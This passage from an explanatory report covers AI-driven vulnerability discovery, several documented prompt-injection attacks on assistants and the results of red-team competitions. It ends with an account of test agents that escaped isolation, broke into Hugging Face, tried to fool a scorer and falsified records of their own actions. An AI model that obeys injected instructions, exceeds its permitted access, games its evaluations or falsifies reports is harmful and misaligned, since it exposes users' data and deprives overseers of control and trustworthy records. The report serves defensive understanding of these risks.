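None of these numbers shows how many flaws the maintainers confirmed. The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but they prioritized the findings that looked most serious, so that rate may not apply to the more than 31,000 candidates they have not reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding can be valid even if somebody had already reported it.

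The models also tend to overstate severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Patrick Garrity, a persistent critic of Anthropic's figures, works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The ledger does not match the totals, and Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September. By either count, maintainers had patched at most about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

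In October Anthropic announced that organisations with early access to Mythos had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count is hard to check and comes from a survey of some of those organisations.

The curl project offers a better check on accuracy because its maintainers publish their verdicts. In May a Mythos scan of curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". In November Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, reported another 45 vulnerabilities to the project. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the other four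 were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

By that count, 89% of the reports did not identify a real vulnerability, though 91% identified something worth fixing. The curl maintainers had recently tightened their definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the success rate somewhat. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked software projects in the world, so a typical program probably contains more serious flaws for a model to find.

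At the start of 2026 Stenberg was still complaining about worthless AI-written reports of invented flaws, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. He writes that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but that the current flood of mostly accurate ones is harder to cope with because the maintainers can't ignore it. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. All of the hundreds of reports it had received in the preceding months had involved AI in some way.

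### From discovery to an installed patch

If a model finds the flaw in the surveyors' upload form, somebody first has to check that it is real, assess how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic says this human review is what limits how fast it discloses flaws. In May it had 827 confirmed, apparently serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone.

The finder then tells the supplier privately and sets a deadline, after which the finder will publish the flaw even if there is no patch. The deadline gives the supplier time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. The software industry's usual deadline is 90 days. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension if the supplier is making progress.

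Anthropic's reason is that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it private protects users for less time. Some evidence supports this. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. Garrity found 18 other flaws that maintainers had patched before they received Anthropic's report. VulnCheck also cites more than 1,600 findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates, but these are mostly weak evidence that others found the same flaws, since Anthropic uses that label when its own models have found a flaw twice.

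A shorter disclosure deadline does not give the supplier more staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that Anthropic already has reports of serious flaws that have passed the 90-day limit without public disclosure. In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. Some software has no maintainer to receive reports. In mid-2025 FreeBSD listed libxslt, a widely used component for processing documents, as unmaintained, with several unfixed vulnerabilities.

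After developers write a fix, they still have to release it. Joe (2026), a contributor to an open-source security mailing list, noted in February that the developers of the document software Ghostscript had added a fix to their source code but had not yet released a version containing it. Users of the latest release still had the flaw while the fix was visible to anyone who read the source code.

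Customers then have to install the new version, and sometimes they don't know how. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and the posts published with it, Stenberg describes a call from a large US power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's code on its Windows computers. The company asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace it. The curl project had fixed the flaws long before, but the company first had to work out which of its programs used the file.

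### When discovery outruns repair

The effect of slow repairs depends on how quickly new flaws are found. If the maintainers of a hypothetical group of software projects receive 1,000 valid findings a month and fix 200, their backlog grows by 800 a month, or 4,800 in six months.

If AI tools also write patches and the maintainers can fix 600 flaws a month, the backlog after six months would be smaller, at 2,400. At 1,000 fixes a month there would be no backlog. If the tools arrive only after the first six months and raise the rate to 1,200 fixes a month, the backlog would shrink by 200 a month and take another two years to clear.

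All of this assumes maintainers can use the patches as fast as the tools write them. If a model drafts 1,000 patches a month but maintainers have time to check only 300, the backlog still reaches 4,200. At curl, a few patches that came with the November reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix.

A backlog of 4,800 findings may also be less alarming than it sounds. If only 50 of each month's 1,000 findings are serious and the maintainers fix those first, no serious flaw stays unfixed for long. Most of the curl findings would be among the harmless ones in such a backlog.

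Anthropic's open-source figures resemble the pessimistic version. On 22 May its totals were 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. From then until 2 November, reported flaws rose by about 650 a month and patches by about 100. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the reports were recent, so part of the gap is temporary, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But the totals also leave out tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has checked.

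Companies that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws within a single version. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed to customers working on their own software. The exposure premise is well supported for open-source software that depends on a few overworked maintainers, but much less so for products with large security teams.

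Faster patching also carries a risk, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and work out what the flaw was. This used to take skill and time. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could exploit flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers immediately run them through AI models to look for similar mistakes. Attackers with comparable models can also use the fixes to find such mistakes.

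Each patch therefore protects the customers who install it quickly and increases the danger to those who don't. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details of the flaw, to give users time to update. The delay helps less if a model can reconstruct those details from the patch. The surveyors, who install patches once a month, could be open to attack for weeks through a flaw that already has a public patch.

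### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Most experts who have compared attackers and defenders expect AI to help attackers more at first. The National Academies' view that attackers can speed up their work more easily than defenders can fits the evidence from curl and Anthropic's totals. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report by CSIS, a Washington research institute, warns of a transition in which attackers move too fast for defenders' established procedures. It adds that the best results for AI in defence still come from controlled tests and pilot projects.

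There is little sign so far that attackers are making much use of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. That is a fair objection to the more dramatic predictions made in April. But the count does not cover flaws that attackers find with their own models and keep to themselves, and attackers who have easier ways into systems may not need new flaws.

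The optimistic long-term argument rests largely on the history of fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues recall that people once feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but defenders now run them continuously on important open-source software. AI could go further by finding flaws before developers release the code. The National Academies add that defenders can see all of their own systems, so their AI tools have more information than an outside attacker's would.

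For this to happen, developers must remove flaws faster than they create them, which is not certain. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. Rewriting old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent many errors in handling memory, would solve only part of the problem. Stenberg estimates that such a language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026.

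A more promising approach is to reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, people could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though that code was supposed to be switched off. The developers changed this, and people can no longer reach about 20% of the code without logging in. This protects against every undiscovered flaw in the closed-off code, so the developers do not have to find and fix each one.

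Even so, better code protects only the people who run it. Defenders will probably gain most where a company writes its own software, searches it for flaws before release and updates customers automatically, as browser makers can. Attackers keep their advantage much longer against a forgotten file at a power company or a component with no maintainer, because the long-term improvements may never reach those systems. A country's power stations could therefore become more vulnerable to attack even as its browsers become safer.

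### Who gets to use the strongest models

Giving defenders a head start makes sense if attackers gain more at first. Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks than about its ability to find flaws. Anthropic first gave access to about fifty organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it added organisations in power, water, healthcare and other sectors, which brought the programme to more than 15 countries, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

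The restrictions also slowed some defenders. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, and Anthropic relaxed that rule only in May, as Quartz (2026) reported. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl and signed a contract but never received access. After several weeks, somebody else ran the scan for him. Curl runs on billions of devices, so maintainers of smaller projects could hardly expect easier access.

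OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that it had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, The Indian Express reported. It is hard to restrict a model's use by attackers without also hindering defenders, because a defender investigating an attack may have to ask the model to explain how malware works or to reproduce an exploit, and an attacker might make the same requests.

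Delangue's account shows that restrictions on American models will not keep defenders from using less restricted ones, which attackers can use too. But it is a single case, told by the victim, and does not show that looser safeguards would make defenders safer overall.

In October Anthropic tried to separate the two groups by checking who its users were. It now offers three levels of access with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The most widely available level covers investigating attacks and analysing malware. Testing other organisations' defences with their permission requires a higher level, and Anthropic and the US government together vet the few organisations allowed to test systems such as power grids. Such vetting could put organisations in some countries at a disadvantage. It also takes time, so it is little help to a company that discovers an intrusion before applying.

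The National Academies think that restricted access can give defenders time but will not last, because capable models spread through many channels. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is a rough guide to how much time defenders would have. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most of the open-source flaws it had reported still had no known patch. More time would help only if maintainers had enough people to fix the flaws, and funding maintainers might achieve more than restricting access for another few months.

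## Flaws in AI agents already in use

A firm that installs an AI agent gives outsiders something new to attack. Patches do not eliminate prompt injection, the best-known weakness of these agents.

### Why prompt injection works

The surveyors' website looks up a client's reports by inserting the client's name into a database command. If its programmers were careless, a visitor could type part of a command into the name field and the database would carry it out. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old, and programmers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries. These pass the name to the database separately from the command, so the database can never treat the name as an instruction.

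A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The developer's rules, the office manager's request and the text of a client's email reach it as a single stream of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that current models enforce no boundary between the two.

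Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. This makes the model less likely to obey them, but it still has to interpret the marking and the email together. A patch for the upload form removes the fault on every server that installs it, but a model trained to resist one wording of an injection may still follow another.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injections because they cannot eliminate the risk.

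### An email assistant with three permissions

If the surveyors' email assistant can read the file server, receive mail from anyone and send messages, a hidden instruction in an email can make it leak a contract. Removing any one of these permissions would prevent the leak, but some are much harder to do without than others.

If the assistant has no access to the file server, it has no contract to leak, but it also can't tell a client what last year's boundary survey found. It can't do its job at all without outside mail. Sending is usually the easiest permission to give up. The assistant then writes drafts, and the office manager checks the text and address of each one before sending it. Checking seven invoice reminders takes the manager a few minutes, and clients who write at night wait until morning for a reply.

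This prevents the leak only if the firm blocks every way the assistant can send data out. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to load a web page or create a calendar entry, and either can carry text to an outsider. The security company Miggo hid an instruction in a Google Calendar invitation, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's meetings, Gemini copied a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event. An attacker could read that event under many companies' calendar settings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

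A prompt injection can also do harm without anything leaving the firm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

David C recommends a broader rule, taken from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While answering a client, the surveyors' assistant could then look up that client's invoices but nobody else's contracts. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Much of an assistant's value comes from answering outsiders' questions with information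 they could not look up themselves.

### Permissions, stored keys and borrowed tools

Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. If an agent holds all its permissions all the time, an attacker who hijacks it while it summarises a newsletter can do as much damage as one who hijacks it while it pays a bill.

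Agents also need credentials for the services they use, and the software that runs them may store many of these in one place. Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026, an advisory described a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later, and after 24 hours they were collecting files that can hold passwords and data, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) explains that the stolen keys gave access to connected databases. This was an ordinary coding flaw rather than a prompt injection, but it was more damaging because the server held keys to other systems.

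Attackers can also exploit an agent through tools from outside suppliers. An agent often reaches these tools through a tool server, which gives the model a written description of each one. The model reads the description, so an attacker can put an injection in it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a server that appeared to offer a random fact of the day. The server later changed its description to alter how the agent used a legitimate WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to a number the attacker controlled. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), approval prompts did not prevent this because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

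Attackers can also corrupt a component before a firm installs it. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner. Help Net Security reports that this probably led to malicious versions of LiteLLM, a component that connects applications to AI models. The security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. In September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

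A fault in one agent can spread to others. Suppose the surveyors' email assistant keeps client notes in a shared file, and the invoice agent reads the file before it sends reminders. An injection that gets into the notes can reach the invoice agent, which never opened the original email and may trust the notes. The security company Radware demonstrated a similar vulnerability in ChatGPT, which it called ZombieAgent. An injected command could persist in the assistant's memory or use the victim's inbox to spread like a worm. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

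### Confirmed flaws and known victims

The best-documented prompt injection in a widely used product is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot read the email along with internal documents and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

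Microsoft had safeguards against each part of this attack, but EchoLeak got past all three. One filter looked for injections, another removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites limited where images could come from. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 paper, describes an earlier email attack on Copilot that used a similar flaw but worked only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and by January 2025 Aim Security had a working version of EchoLeak.

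ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have found no sign of the theft in its own records.

| Product | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Repair | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
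| Microsoft 365 Copilot | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Extract internal data by sending an email | May 2025 | None known |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | ShadowLeak | Extract inbox data by sending an email | August 2025 | No public evidence of victims |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Run code on a server without logging in | Version 1.9.0, 2026 | Yes, within about a day of the advisory |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Run code on a server without logging in | July 2026 | Yes, on CISA's list from 5 August 2026 |

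The CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both ratings measure what the flaw made possible, not whether anyone lost data.

The known attacks in the table all used ordinary coding flaws. In one of these campaigns, a hacker in China used a DeepSeek model as an agent to search for targets and attack them, according to research by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported in The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). When a target's restrictive settings blocked an attempt on Langflow, the agent looked for other flaws, including some in n8n, a similar tool for building agents.

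Researchers showed with EchoLeak and ShadowLeak that real products could leak data. This is stronger evidence than a test on a simulated agent, but it doesn't show that users were harmed. No victims are known, which is only partly reassuring because a successful injection can hide its own traces. Unlike ransomware, which victims notice at once, EchoLeak would have shown its victims at most a broken image.

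There is better evidence that people are attempting such attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.1 million web pages that a browser agent had read and automatic checks had flagged as possible attacks. It found text meant to redirect an agent on 58,036 of them. That is about 5%, but because the pages were already suspicious, it is a poor guide to how common injections are on the web as a whole. The security company Check Point's detections of injections in outside material rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, according to figures cited by SmarterArticles. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents. None of this shows how many attempts succeeded against real users.

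### Whether newer models resist better

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on the competition, which tested 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the participant tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants could attack through the conversation or plant instructions in material the agent would read.

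Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and some 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The study reports higher success rates because it counts sessions, in which a participant could try more than once. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted instructions in 27.1%. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once. When Zou and colleagues replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, most of the models committed nearly every violation within ten tries.

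Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up competition with 13 mostly newer models, 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1% does not measure progress, because the new rates count attempts rather than sessions and the attacks had to meet a stricter test.

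Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out or guess. But even with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 140 independent attempts. In practice, the odds depend heavily on the task. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

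By autumn 2026, attacks from this competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this meant developers had solved the problem. They had sixteen AI agents share notes and try up to 320 injections on each of 100 simulated tasks. The injections were meant to make the target use a harmless but unrelated tool, for example to record somebody's blood pressure while it was booking a tutoring session.

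Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, withstood every attempted attack in 66 of the 100 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three leading open-weight models did so in only one each. Better models improve attacks as well as defences. Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every task when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but in only 87 tasks when the attacker was another copy of Argon.

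These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google adds outside the model, and a model may be more likely to record a blood pressure reading than to steal a contract. In a smaller comparison with those protections on, a weaker attacker with up to 25 tries at each task succeeded in 6 of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

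Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed and revised attacks. They tested seven models as agents, using injections from real web pages. Left unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49–4% of tasks. After the researchers' software revised them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five models. Against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, attacks meant to make the agent change something succeeded less often (8% and 29%) than attacks meant to make it give a false answer.

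Test scores can also make a model look safer than it is. *INFUSE* (2026), another set of tests, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs but only 3.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A spending limit had cut that model's runs short, so the low figure doesn't show that the model resisted the attacks.

Newer models clearly resist known injections better, and the best of them also resist tailored ones better. But an attacker who can keep revising an injection still succeeds fairly often. An attacker emailing the surveyors would rarely see how their assistant responds to each attempt, which makes revision harder, but could get an account with the same assistant and practise on it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

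### How far the defences help

Training seems to affect resistance to attacks more than general ability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but Dziemian and colleagues measured attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. However, published training methods have often been shown to work only against fixed attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes one such method, claims resistance only to fixed attacks. An attempt to test it against attacks that adapt mostly failed to start, and the paper rightly does not count that failure as evidence of resistance.

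A filter checks incoming text for attacks and blocks any it flags before the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate overall of the general-purpose models they tried as filters, but it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4–5% but missed more attacks. A small detector that the researchers built scored better overall than either, though they trained and tested it on pages from the same collection.

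Models sometimes follow injections that they can recognise as attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. A separate check may therefore be worthwhile even if it uses the same model as the agent, as long as it happens before the agent acts. According to TechRadar, the security company Salt Labs found that Manus, an agent with access to Gmail, warned its user about a malicious email only after running the code inside. Manus's developers have since fixed that flaw.

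Separating permissions is more reliable because it works even when nobody recognises the attack. One model could read the surveyors' incoming mail and pass on only an invoice number and a date, while a second model, which can use the firm's tools, never receives the email. An injection might falsify the date, but it couldn't instruct the second model to send a contract. However, the system can't handle a request that doesn't fit this format, such as a client asking for a copy of an old plan at a different scale.

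Human approval helps when a person can see exactly what the agent is about to do and has time to check it. The office manager can read seven reminders properly, but probably not a log of several hundred steps. Dziemian and colleagues note that such logs are often too long and complex for users to inspect effectively, so most people judge an agent by its final answer, which an injection can falsify.

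### Whether anyone expects a cure

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection, and he warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it. His argument concerns current language models, so it may not apply to a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. For now, he advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

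Developers' own researchers largely agree with the agencies that prompt injection remains unsolved. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the problem "quite far from solved" and argue that training models to resist injections is not enough alone. Dziemian and co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, also call for defences in the design of the whole system. It is uncertain how much risk is left once a firm has combined several defences, since many of the tests examine one defence at a time.

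David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Many website owners came to rely on databases before protecting their sites, and attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after about a decade of breaches. Unlike those website owners, the owners of AI agents have no complete fix available.

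## Agents that broke into systems without being told to

The control premise is about agents that attack when neither the company running them nor an outsider has told them to. This excludes prompt injection, where an outsider directs the attack. The best-documented example of an attack nobody asked for is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

Two accounts from 26 August give most of the detail. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs the agents' actions and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents wrote to one another and in their own reasoning. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public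 information. OpenAI also used their findings in its report, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. As in AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, the agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden "flag". Each agent was told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

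Some of the tasks are impossible, because not every vulnerability can be exploited and it is hard to tell in advance which ones can. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs have this problem. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

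OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. The agents also lacked two protections that customers get, which are standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with safeguards on.

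### From the first message to the break-in

The trouble began in training, about two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. The note was in an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's research systems. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI noticed.

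A month later, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and investigators then discovered how much control the agents had gained. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw they had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

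OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Within hours some were back on the internet, and by the end of 8 July they had a new message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. A few agents acted as coordinators. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

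On 10 July an agent found working logins for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's own credentials. By that afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, or 58% of those that used the board. Some of the others had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly joined in. Many agents then stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

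Accounts of the incident give different dates because they cover different events. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dates the agents' conduct from May to July because it includes the training runs. OpenAI set Wijk and colleagues a period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their transcripts come from 7 July onwards. Fortune (2026) gives only that shorter period. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

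OpenAI's timeline puts the first entry on the message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. Both are probably right, because the agent that started the board made test entries for about seven hours before using it to ask for help.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that serve its users, and gained full control of at least one. They obtained administrator access to one cluster of machines, along with credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They downloaded four private collections of source code and some private datasets. They also changed one private collection of code and proposed the change for inclusion, but the change never reached a release.

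The agents also used an exposed login to store files in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says that its own platform remained secure.

The documented harm was mostly the loss of private information and the work of repair. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The harm was modest for such a deep intrusion, seemingly because the agents were looking for something of little value to anyone else. An extortionist with the same database credentials could have done far more damage.

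### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began to discover its role only because agents were now attacking OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

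On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

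By then OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, although it found one more copy in use on 29 July. It has since extended automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It may be right, but it built them knowing what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the on-call staff received an alert, found its cause and let the test continue.

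### What the agents were trying to do

Early reports described the break-in as a search for answers. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym and might not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues found that the roughly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were mainly looking for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

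The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent declined after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified parts of them. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

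A weakness of these findings is that they rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues used it because most transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. The investigation is therefore more likely to have understated the deception than to have invented it.

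### Incidents in other companies' tests

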